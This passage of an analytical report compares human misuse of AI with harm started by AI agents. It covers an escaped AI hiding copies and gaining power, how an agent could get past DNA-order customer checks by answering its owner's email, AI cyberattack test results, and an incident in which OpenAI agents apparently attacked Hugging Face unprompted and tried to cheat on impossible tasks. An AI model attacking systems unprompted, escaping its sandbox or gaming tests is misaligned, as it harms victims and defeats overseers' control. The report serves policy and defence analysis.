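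In terms of the formula, Nielsen claims that the harm from people could be unacceptable by itself. Even if it is, unprompted agents still add to the harm. In the earlier invented example, people caused $100,000 of expected harm a year and agents added $10,000. Agents would still add $10,000 if people caused ten times as much. We may not need agency to show that powerful AI is dangerous, but it still affects how dangerous AI is and which defences are worthwhile.

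Nielsen wouldn't disagree, and emphatically denies claiming that rogue ASI won't occur. The dispute is about priorities. Nielsen thinks the focus on rogue AI has led people who find it implausible to dismiss the whole danger. That focus has also drawn researchers into alignment work, which makes AI more attractive to customers and so hastens the arrival of dangerous capabilities. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made ChatGPT much more polite. This contributed to the product's success and so to the race that followed.

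In a postscript criticizing the essay, Nielsen admits to not knowing what people should do instead, but suggests judging any piece of safety work by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governance and defences in the rest of society.

### What an escaped AI adds

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has given several reasons to treat rogue AI as a different threat from misuse. He gave them in a discussion of *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023), a post about making models harder to manipulate. Someone had suggested that if catastrophes are hard to cause, people should worry less about both misuse and sudden extinction caused by rogue AI. Greenblatt agreed about sudden extinction but thought the difficulty was much less reassuring about AI takeover.

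A malicious person with a chatbot has to want the catastrophe, ask the right questions without alerting the company, and solve whatever problems the AI can't. An escaped AI could supply all the drive and competence itself. It could spend months acquiring money and recruiting and training human helpers. Once people noticed it, they might have few good options, because it could be running in places they couldn't find, and shutting down the internet would be extremely damaging and only postpone the problem. It could also gain power without causing a sudden catastrophe, by allying with a rogue state or running an AI laboratory that builds even more powerful systems.

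Greenblatt compares an escaped AI with a person who uses AI as a tool, whereas Ngo compares the escaped AI with an agent that a person has sent. Only some of Greenblatt's points apply to Ngo's comparison.

| Greenblatt's point | Term in the formula | Does it also set an unprompted agent apart from a criminal's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| It supplies the drive | Attempt rate | Yes, because no person has to want the harm |
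| It supplies the competence | Number of able actors; chance of success | No, because the criminal's agent does too |
| It can work for months | Chance of success | Only if the criminal's agent needs more supervision |
| People have fewer options once they notice | Damage | Partly: there may be no criminal to arrest, but a hidden copy is hard to find whoever launched it |
| It can gain power without a sudden catastrophe | Chance of success; damage | No, because people can take these routes too |

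Part of the contrast also comes from the AI's escape rather than its agency. An escaped AI doesn't have to get its requests past a company's monitors, but neither does a terrorist who privately runs a downloaded model.

Greenblatt and Ngo can therefore both be right. In 2023, when Greenblatt wrote, most people who misused AI still had to do most of the work themselves. As criminals delegate more of that work to AI, the differences in competence and persistence shrink. The main differences left are the AI's own drive and the difficulty of stopping it, which later sections examine.

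### When fixing one problem worsens the other

A measure that reduces misalignment can also make misuse easier. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly do this, at least for future AI that surpasses humans in almost every cognitive ability. A malicious person can't carry out a long plan with an AI that ignores instructions, and training the AI to be helpful and predictable removes that obstacle. The AI's developers, or anyone who steals its weights, can also use the same techniques to give it malicious goals.

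In the invented example, 1.1 attempts a year led to 0.011 successes. Suppose new training eliminates unprompted attempts but also makes the model more obedient, which raises people's chance of success from 1% to 1.2%. The total rises to 0.012 successes a year, though an analyst who looked only at misalignment would call the training a complete success.

The trade-off isn't inevitable. Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests, which helps prevent misuse, though users keep finding ways around this training. *Misalignment or misuse?* calls the matter "necessarily speculative" and suggests that some research could reduce one risk without increasing the other, such as work on making a model's behaviour more stable when someone tries to manipulate it.

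A legislator can support many policies without deciding whether misuse or misalignment is worse. Less competition between developers, risk assessments by outsiders, clear liability and checks on customers could each reduce one risk without obviously increasing the other. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge. It gives more people the chance to misuse the model and makes it harder to ensure the model stays aligned, but it also helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies.

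The line also affects what policymakers pay attention to. CSIS finds that they are increasingly aware of misuse and starting to address it, but less aware of misalignment. If they treated the two as one problem, measures against criminals might seem to cover both, even where those measures do nothing to stop an honest user's agent from causing harm. But *AI-enabled coups* suggests that combining the arguments could help, because people who see no strong evidence of misalignment might still support slowing AI development to prevent a human coup.

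These papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Ngo disagrees with Shah and colleagues about how much of the technical work overlaps, and the amount of overlap differs from one defence to another. The sharper conflict is over Nielsen's claim that alignment work does more harm than good by speeding up AI. Someone could accept all of Ngo's pairs and still reject that claim if unprompted attempts are common enough and alignment training prevents enough of them.

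## Does DNA synthesis screening stop an AI agent as well as a person?

AI companies run most of the safeguards described so far. Other safeguards control physical goods, and some of these controls are older than the AI systems they may now have to stop. Whether such a control works as well against an AI agent as against a person depends on how it stops people.

A control can check the item, check the person, or rely on fear of punishment. Airports do all three. A scanner finds the knife in a suitcase, an officer compares a passport with a face, and a sign warns that smugglers go to prison. If a robot packed a suitcase and sent it unaccompanied, the scanner would still find the knife, but the officer would have no face to check and the sign would deter nobody.

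In the expected-harm formula, screening the ordered DNA lowers the chance of success for every attacker with the same capabilities, whether human or AI. Screening the customer lowers it only for attackers who can't pass as a legitimate customer. Fear of punishment lowers the attempt rate, but only among attackers with something to lose.

DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence, a string of chemical letters called nucleotides. Biologists order it online for research on vaccines, crops and much else. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe synthesis as the point where a digital sequence, however it was designed, becomes a physical molecule. Synthesis is therefore a chokepoint for AI agents too, because a sequence in a file can't infect anyone. An agent or person who obtains the DNA is still far from having a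 weapon, and Chan and colleagues find that hands-on laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier.

Concern about the misuse of synthetic DNA predates modern AI. After scientists synthesized poliovirus in 2002, private companies began voluntarily screening DNA orders, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

### From the order to the parcel

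DNA synthesis companies usually take orders through a website. They need an account to bill and a delivery address, so they assume that someone is responsible for the order, but they don't have to assume that a human filled in the form.

Software then compares the order with *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins, and this comparison does not depend on who placed the order. Under the 2024 US framework, the software had to examine every 200-nucleotide window of an order, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

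The company also verifies the customer's identity and legitimacy (whether they have a good reason to want the DNA). Both checks assume a person or institution with a name and some history. Companies do these checks unevenly. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) warned in June that some providers may not screen customers thoroughly or keep records of past orders. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece in The Scientist by a biosecurity campaigner, calls for more consistent customer checks.

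When the software finds a match, a human reviewer takes over. A match doesn't prove bad intent, because a vaccine laboratory may need part of a dangerous virus. The reviewer can look into the customer's work and ask what the DNA is for. This assumes that somebody can answer and whoever answers is the one who decided to place the order.

Last, the company keeps a record and may alert the authorities. Both practices were in the protocol that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, adopted in 2009 (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*). Records let investigators trace a dangerous sequence to its buyer. They may also deter buyers who know this and fear getting caught.

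Some laboratories make their own DNA on a *benchtop synthesizer* instead of ordering it from a company. No outsider sees the sequences unless the machine sends them to someone for screening.

### What the rules require

The US government long relied mainly on suppliers' own word that they screened. On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a stricter National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The new policy requires anyone with federal funding for life-sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.

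According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a supplier can qualify only if it runs every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), checks who its customers are, alerts the authorities to flagged orders, and stores its records for at least eight years. NIST will test screeners and suppliers by posing as an attacker. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

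The policy also covers new benchtop machines, which must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This checks only the item, so it doesn't depend on whether a student, a terrorist or an AI agent sent the job.

The government will phase in these duties over 340 days, and the policy will take full effect in October 2027. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

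The policy's main limit is that it requires screening only when the buyer is spending federal money. NTI points out that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. This gap weakens the control against both people and AI agents, since either could place an unscreened private order.

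*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in the Chinese science press, relayed American experts' reactions gathered by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but wasn't sure that NIST would get the money for its new duties. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped the policy would push suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines. The government encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use. Gronvall also said that scientists can modify DNA in other ways, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a pandemic of any origin.

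Congress could require screening regardless of federal funding. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S.3741, would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules requiring suppliers to screen for sequences of concern and check customers' identity and legitimacy. Auditors would test suppliers at random, and courts could fine individual violators up to $500,000 and organizations up to $750,000. The bill also calls for a way to detect risky orders that no single supplier could recognize from its own records.

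S.3741 and a House bill, H.R. 10197, are still pending. NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the combined bill early in its next term, which starts in January 2027.

Mandatory DNA synthesis screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking legislators to require screening and record-keeping. So did executives of the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who is sceptical of many claims about AI. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organized the letter, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

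FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) makes a case for screening that doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. The signatories concede that the evidence on today's threat is "genuinely mixed". They worry that AI will give bad actors knowledge they used to lack, so the attacker they have in mind is human. Their argument doesn't require an AI that orders DNA on its own initiative, but the sequence check they ask for would also apply to one.

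Britain has screening guidance but no mandate. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is meant to address "deliberate or accidental misuse". If an honest scientist's agent placed a dangerous order unprompted, that would presumably count as accidental misuse. According to the American advocacy group ARI (2026), by January 2026 the British government had said it would consider a mandate, and the European Commission had included screening in a proposed biotechnology law. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening in response to American law, to keep their access to the American market.

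### When AI changes the sequence

Screening DNA orders is only useful if it recognizes the dangerous sequences. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to design new variants of proteins of concern, and some of the designs got past screening software. The researchers worked with four synthesis providers to repair the software before publishing. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports the repair but says significant risks remain.

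In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Horvitz (2026), later tested how well such repairs hold up by giving four recently patched tools shorter, harder-to-detect pieces of AI-altered sequences. Two of the tools detected them robustly, even at 50 nucleotides, which exceeded the American framework's standard. The other two improved after an upgrade. The results are encouraging for these four tools but provide little evidence about suppliers that use older software or none. Horvitz still thinks it urgent to develop other kinds of screening, because AI design will keep improving.

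For comparing attackers, the important point is that disguising a sequence is a capability. If an AI system can do it, it can do it for a terrorist or by its own choice. Better design tools would therefore get more dangerous orders past the software for both, without changing the agents' share of the total. (People without access to such AI would gain nothing, so the agents' share would rise somewhat if many attackers were in that position.)

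The total risk could still become unacceptable. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, say that the abilities of AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate unless they are patched further. They are optimistic about the patches, but admit that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. Their strategy also requires securing benchtop synthesizers, and they know of nobody who works on that full-time.

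### Who answers for the order?

Customer checks are harder to apply to AI agents. For example, a university biologist might give an agent a budget and permission to order supplies, and the agent might then order a sequence of concern that the biologist never asked for and would not have approved.

The screening software flags the order just as it would flag a terrorist's. The customer check is much less effective, because the customer is a real university with a laboratory. S.3741 would let suppliers offer faster review to universities with a good record. This makes sense for honest scientists, but an agent working for one of them would also benefit from the university's record.

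A human reviewer, however, may do better against this agent than against a criminal, who would have an explanation ready. If the reviewer phones the biologist, the biologist will say that the order is a mistake. This check fails if the reviewer emails instead and the agent answers the biologist's email.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the phone call could matter. Suppose outsiders with no laboratory place one dangerous order a year, and unprompted agents in approved laboratories place one every ten years. The software flags 90% of these orders. Reviewers refuse every flagged order from an outsider. If they check only a laboratory's credentials, they approve half of the flagged orders from approved laboratories.

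| Who places the order | Orders a year | Missed by the software | Flagged but approved | Chance of getting the DNA | Orders filled a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Agent, reviewer checks credentials | 0.1 | 10% | 45% | 55% | 0.055 |
| Agent, reviewer also asks the biologist | 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0.01 |

If reviewers check only credentials, agents place 9% of the dangerous orders but receive about 35% of the DNA. If reviewers also ask the biologist, the agents' share of the DNA falls to 9%, the same as their share of the orders. A malicious biologist would still have a 55% chance of getting the DNA, since asking them wouldn't help.

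So the agent's advantage comes from its position inside a trusted institution, and a human insider has the same advantage. For an agent that had escaped its owner and had no institution behind it, the customer check would be a serious obstacle, as it is for a human outsider.

The published rules give suppliers little guidance on software that orders on somebody's behalf. S.3741 requires checks on "customers" but doesn't define the word or mention orders placed by software. The American health department's guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarizes, counts "principal users" and "end users" as customers and recommends verifying the legitimacy of everyone who receives a sequence of concern. Those terms cover the head of a laboratory and the colleague who opens the parcel, but they don't obviously cover a program that chooses what to order and never handles it.

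This question will come up more often as laboratories automate. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes laboratories that can run experiments with little or no active human participation. It also notes that the November policy places its duties on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models. A laboratory that lets an agent order DNA would therefore be responsible for the purchases, while the company that trained the agent might not be.

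Under that arrangement, punishment can have some influence on agents, but only through their owners. A university that could lose its federal funding over one bad purchase has a strong reason to limit what its agents can buy. The agent has no career or liberty to lose. The open letter's signatories say that "awareness of traceability itself deters misuse", which is plausible for people but untested for AI agents. An agent might avoid actions that would get it shut down, but a supplier can't rely on that.

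Some of the proposed improvements also rely partly on fear. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a roadmap from the Institute for Progress, sets out goals of getting more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and of keeping bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This uncertainty is a strong deterrent to a person who risks arrest by guessing wrong, but a weaker one to an AI agent that risks only a refusal. The refusal still keeps the DNA out of the agent's reach.

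| Step | What it relies on | Does it need a responsible person behind the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the sequence | The item | No |
| Blocking unapproved jobs on a benchtop machine | The item | No |
| Verifying the customer | The person | Yes, and an agent may pass on its owner's good name |
| Reviewing a flagged order | The item and the person | Yes, unless the reviewer refuses because of the sequence alone |
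| Tracing an order from records | The person | Yes, to find someone who can stop the agent |
| Penalties | Fear of punishment | Yes, to limit what the agent can do |

The first two rows cover human-directed and AI-directed harm alike. Suppliers could make their review of flagged orders cover both by asking a named person to confirm each order through a channel that the customer's agents can't use. S.3741 would let the Commerce Department require this, because the department would decide how suppliers must verify their customers.

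## Do drone controls and power-grid protections depend on who is attacking?

DNA suppliers can check the item ordered, check the person ordering it, or rely on fear of punishment. Checking the item is the most dependable of these against an AI agent. Governments use a similar mix of measures to protect airspace and electricity grids. Drone law relies heavily on finding whoever is flying the drone, while grid rules mostly govern who or what can connect to a control system.

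### Rules for whoever is flying

In the United States, owners must register any drone that weighs 250 grams or more with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), along with any lighter drone they use for work. The FAA's *How to Register Your Drone* lists what owners need: an address, a phone number, the drone's make and model, and a payment card. Registration costs $5 and lasts three years. The European Union registers operators rather than individual drones. Its requirement also starts at 250 grams, and it covers most lighter drones that carry a camera.

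Drone registration helps police identify the owner of a recovered drone after an attack. It can't physically stop the attack, because an unregistered drone flies just as well as a registered one.

*Remote identification* makes that easier. The drone broadcasts an identifier by radio, along with its own position and that of its controls. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) gave manufacturers until September 2022 to comply and pilots until September 2023. The EU has required something similar of most new drones since 2024. The US rule places the duty on people, since under the federal regulations in the eCFR "a person may operate" such a drone only if the equipment works from takeoff to shutdown and nobody has disabled it.

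Registration and remote identification work well if a farmer's AI agent sends a registered crop-spraying drone over a crowded stadium without the farmer foreseeing or wanting it. The drone's broadcast leads the police to the farmer, who can help them stop it. If the agent had escaped its owner's control, the police might trace the signal and find only a machine. A human attacker would probably ignore the rules altogether, but a drone that broadcasts nothing stands out from nearby drones that comply, whoever launched it.

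Geographic limits on drones come in two forms, and the first is a legal boundary. In 2026 the FAA closed the airspace around World Cup matches, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned that intruders could face penalties of up to $100,000, confiscation or criminal charges. Federal agencies still recorded more than 600 drone incursions at American venues by 20 June, nine days into the tournament, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule on How Local Law Enforcement* (2026). Most of those pilots were probably careless rather than hostile, but if a $100,000 penalty doesn't keep hobbyists out, it won't do much to deter an AI agent that has no money to lose.

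The second form is a *geofence*, software that stops the drone at the boundary. It checks the aircraft's position, so it works against any attacker who can't change the software. Neither the US nor the EU relies much on geofences. EU rules require many drones to warn their pilots about restricted zones, and in January 2025 DJI, the largest manufacturer, replaced its automatic no-fly zones in the US with warnings. These warnings work only if somebody is paying attention and wants to obey the law.

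American and EU exporters need a licence to send certain drones abroad, including those that can fly for an hour or more beyond the operator's sight. Officials consider the destination, the buyer and the intended use. These export controls may keep long-range aircraft from a hostile army, but they don't stop an AI agent from taking over a drone already in the country, because that doesn't require an export licence.

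The US also restricts drone imports. Holland & Knight describe an "unrelenting focus" on limiting the import, marketing and use of foreign-made drones on national-security grounds. Import limits screen drones by manufacturer, which matters because a manufacturer can usually change the software on every drone it has sold. A foreign government could abuse that power, and so could an AI system that had broken into the manufacturer's network.

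### Stopping the aircraft

Police who jam, hack or shoot down a drone may break American laws on wiretapping, computer crime and the destruction of aircraft, so they need explicit permission. Some federal agencies have had it since 2018, and the SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 extended it to state and local police and prison officers. The FCC, which regulates radio in the US, lists what they may protect, including major events, prisons and critical infrastructure.

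The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes the conditions for police action against drones that took effect in July. Officers who take an online course may detect and track drones and warn their operators. Only those who also complete a two-week residential course may disable, seize or destroy drones. They must conclude that there is a credible threat before acting, keep their response proportionate to it, and tell the FAA within five minutes of switching on their equipment. By 1 July, the FBI's training centre had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies.

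In the federal agencies' version of the law, the aircraft itself must pose the credible threat. An officer who sees a drone diving at a crowd doesn't have to know who is flying it, or whether anyone is. Interception therefore covers both human-directed and AI-directed harm. In the EU, national law decides who may intercept a drone, but physically stopping one works the same way there.

On-board autonomy makes warnings and signal jamming less useful against drones, but nets and bullets still work. A warning needs an operator who can receive it, and jamming the control signal does little to an aircraft that is navigating by itself.

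How hard a drone is to intercept depends on whether it needs a radio link, not on whether the attacker is a person or an AI. People can launch self-guided drones too. An AI agent might even depend more on the link, because the most capable models run in data centres far from the drone, on much more hardware than it could carry. An agent steering a drone live is therefore as vulnerable to jamming as a human pilot.

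EU law addresses drone autonomy directly. Its lightest set of rules, which covers most hobby flying, excludes flights in which the pilot cannot intervene. Such flights need specific approval, which lets the authorities examine the aircraft and its safeguards. This helps when an honest operator's system might go wrong, but not against a terrorist, who wouldn't apply for approval.

### Getting to the controls of a power grid

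A power company has an office network, which handles email and bills, and an *operational technology* (OT) network, which runs physical equipment such as the circuit breakers that connect and disconnect power lines. Anyone who wants to cause a blackout by computer has to reach the OT network, usually through the office network.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the high-voltage grid in the US and much of Canada. Companies must put important control systems behind an electronic perimeter with few entry points and monitor the traffic through those points. Employees who connect remotely must go through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in at least two ways, such as a password and a physical token. The standards also require locks, entry logs, recovery plans, and seven-year criminal record checks for employees. When an employee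 leaves, the company has 24 hours to remove their access.

The EU's NIS2 directive covers many more industries in less detail. It requires companies to control access, use multi-factor authentication where appropriate, and prepare to keep running during an attack, but leaves most technical choices to them and to national authorities. Companies must take an "all-hazards approach", which means preparing for fires and floods as well as hackers. Those that break the rules can be fined €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

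Network separation is the grid protection most similar to DNA sequence screening, because neither depends on who the attacker is. An attacker with no connection to a circuit breaker can't operate it remotely, whether the attacker is a spy, a teenager or an AI agent.

Authentication is more complicated, because a password doesn't show who is using it. An outside agent without one faces the same obstacle as an outside criminal. But an agent working for a control-room engineer may already have the engineer's access, much as a biologist's agent benefits from the university's reputation when it orders DNA. The seven-year criminal background check doesn't help, because the agent has no criminal record and the engineer may not have one either. The company can protect itself better by giving the agent its own account with fewer permissions, and by requiring a person to approve dangerous commands,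 using a device the agent can't operate.

Fences and guards protect mainly against people. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers by firing on a substation in Metcalf, California. The following year, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) adopted a standard on the physical security of critical substations. An AI agent can't physically attack a substation itself, so it has fewer ways to attack a grid than a person does, unless it recruits someone or controls a robot.

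This difference affects how much each protection reduces the risk from agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make one attempt a year by computer and one in person, that agents make 0.1 attempts a year by computer, and that every attempt has a 1% chance of success.

| Protection | People's successes a year | Agents' successes a year | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.001 | 5% |
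| Separated networks, which cut success by computer tenfold | 0.011 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Fences and guards, which cut success in person tenfold | 0.011 | 0.001 | 8% |

Separating networks stops nine-tenths of the agents' successful attacks but less than half of the people's. The barrier is the same for every intruder, but people can get around it by attacking in person, which agents can't do. These figures assume that people don't switch from network attacks to attacks in person. If separation led more of them to switch, people's successful attacks would fall by less, and the agents' share of successes would fall further.

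### How well have separated networks held up in tests?

Researchers have tested AI agents on simulated industrial networks several times in 2026. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the part of the test that involved ordinary office computing, so the result is weak evidence about its ability with industrial equipment.

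AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model then finished the test in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the test as a seven-step attack. The simulated network was small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside it. AISI said its evidence didn't show how these abilities would carry over to defended real-world systems.

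Two later reports came from outside government. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes research in which Claude could help hackers plan attacks on the small computers that control equipment at water utilities. In October, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that AI models had achieved all eight attack goals set in its laboratory and moved a robot arm within minutes (Pogorelec, 2026, *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*). Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, the models reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). Booz Allen sells cyber defence, so it has some interest in alarming results. Its laboratory was also isolated from any real plant.

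The strongest result concerns an office network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in every completed run, the two OpenAI models broke into a hardened company network that had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access.

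Zero Energy matters for the grid, even though it is not an industrial test, because office computing had stopped Mythos Preview in April. If the best models can now get through a well-protected office network, power companies will have to rely more on the barrier between that network and the circuit breakers.

A person chose the goal in each of these tests, so the results give no evidence about how often an agent would attack unprompted, and neither does OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra. The US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced a tool that could help companies learn more. It lets a tester change one thing at a time, such as the model's instructions or its tools, and make a scenario harder until the model fails. The department hasn't published results, but says grid operators can use the tool to study both AI defenders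 and AI attackers.

### Turning the power back on by hand

On 23 December 2015, hackers broke into three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had spent months inside the office networks and stolen employees' passwords, which let them into the control systems. They opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, and some 225,000 customers lost power. They also damaged the companies' software, so the operators couldn't close the breakers again from the control room.

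The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months.

Separated networks and authentication had failed, but manual operation still worked. In the expected-harm formula, manual operation reduced the damage from a successful attack but not its chance of success. It would have worked the same way if an AI agent had opened the breakers, because a crew with the right keys can restore power without knowing who cut it. A later section discusses whether an AI agent, which runs on electricity, would want a blackout at all.

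Punishment contributed much less. In 2020 the US charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, but had little prospect of trying them. Fear of punishment is a weak control against human attackers too when their government protects them.

Manual operation needs equipment that people can work by hand and enough people who know how to use it. Power companies save money by automating substations and employing fewer crews, but this leaves them less able to switch to manual operation as the Ukrainians did, whether the attacker is a human or an AI.

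### Robots as a way into the physical world

So far, lacking a body has limited what AI agents can do. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) argue that this limit may not last. Millions of robots, including self-driving cars and drones, are already in use, and they far outnumber the American government's civilian and military workforce. Software controls all of these robots. If many of them share a flaw, an attacker who finds it could give those robots malicious instructions all at once.

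RAND is mainly concerned about what happens if developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Robots could then carry out instructions with some intelligence instead of crashing or stopping. RAND writes that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

The attacker in this argument can be a person or an AI. RAND's table of threats lists states, organized groups and individuals, but the text includes "misaligned AGI" alongside hostile states as a possible source of the largest attacks. Robots would add more to an AI's options than to a person's, because people can already do physical tasks themselves. Robots would still help human attackers commit violence from a distance, with less risk of injury or arrest.

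RAND is fairly optimistic about most robots. It says existing good practice for computer-controlled machines could reduce the risks "if properly applied". Its proposals include robots that accept software updates only through a cable at an authorized charging station, ignore wireless signals from anyone but an authorized controller, and obey transmitters that signal them to keep away from places like oil refineries. It also proposes giving a robot only the abilities its job requires, since a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid.

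RAND is more worried about robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and run an advanced AI model on board. It thinks governments may need to ban this combination in some places. But the same abilities make the robots valuable, and RAND finds few restrictions, if any, that would reduce the danger without an economic cost. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because some manufacturers would ignore it and there would be too many robots to inspect.

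The paper gives no probability for this scenario, which depends on AGI and on much better robots than most people have seen. "If properly applied" is also a big condition, since owners and manufacturers often neglect updates on the devices they have now. The argument is most convincing as a reason to build in physical limits early, because a weak motor limits what a robot can do whoever takes over its software, whereas a legal duty on the owner does not stop a hijacker.

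RAND suggests making manufacturers liable for unsafe robots, and NERC and the EU already fine power companies with poor defences. These penalties give companies a reason to keep out every kind of attacker, as universities have when they could lose their research funding.

| Control | What it checks or acts on | Which harm it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Drone registration | The owner | Human-directed; AI-directed if the owner can stop the agent |
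| Remote identification | The drone's signal and its controls | Both for spotting a suspicious drone; mainly human-directed for tracing it |
| Legal no-fly zones | The operator's willingness to obey | Mainly human-directed |
| Geofences | The drone's position | Both, if the attacker can't change the software |
| Export controls | The buyer and destination | Mainly human-directed |
| Import limits | The manufacturer | Both, for attacks through the manufacturer |
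| Jamming | The radio link | Both, if the drone needs the link |
| Capturing or destroying a drone | The aircraft | Both |
| Separated networks | The connection | Both |
| Authentication | Passwords and devices | Both for outsiders; weak against trusted people and their agents |
| Criminal-record checks | The employee's past | Human-directed |
| Fences and guards | Anything with a body | Human-directed; AI-directed if the AI uses a robot or recruits a person |
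| Manual operation | The damage | Both |
| Limits on a robot's strength and updates | The machine | Both |
| Criminal penalties | A person with something to lose | Human-directed |
| Fines and liability for companies | The company's defences | Both |

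## What happened when AI agents attacked real systems without being told to?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, the AI model hub, without being told to. In the tests on simulated power plants and company networks, by contrast, a person told the AI models what to attack. The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of AI-directed harm so far, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outsiders have all published accounts of it.

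Hugging Face, the victim, published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI later published a technical report. The outside investigators came from METR and from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), analyses the agents' messages to each other and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. Here, what an agent "believed" or "wanted" refers to what it wrote in that reasoning.

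### A test that some agents could not pass

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It intended each agent to work alone in a sealed environment with no internet access.

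From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and gave some of them enough computing power to work for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up, and many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

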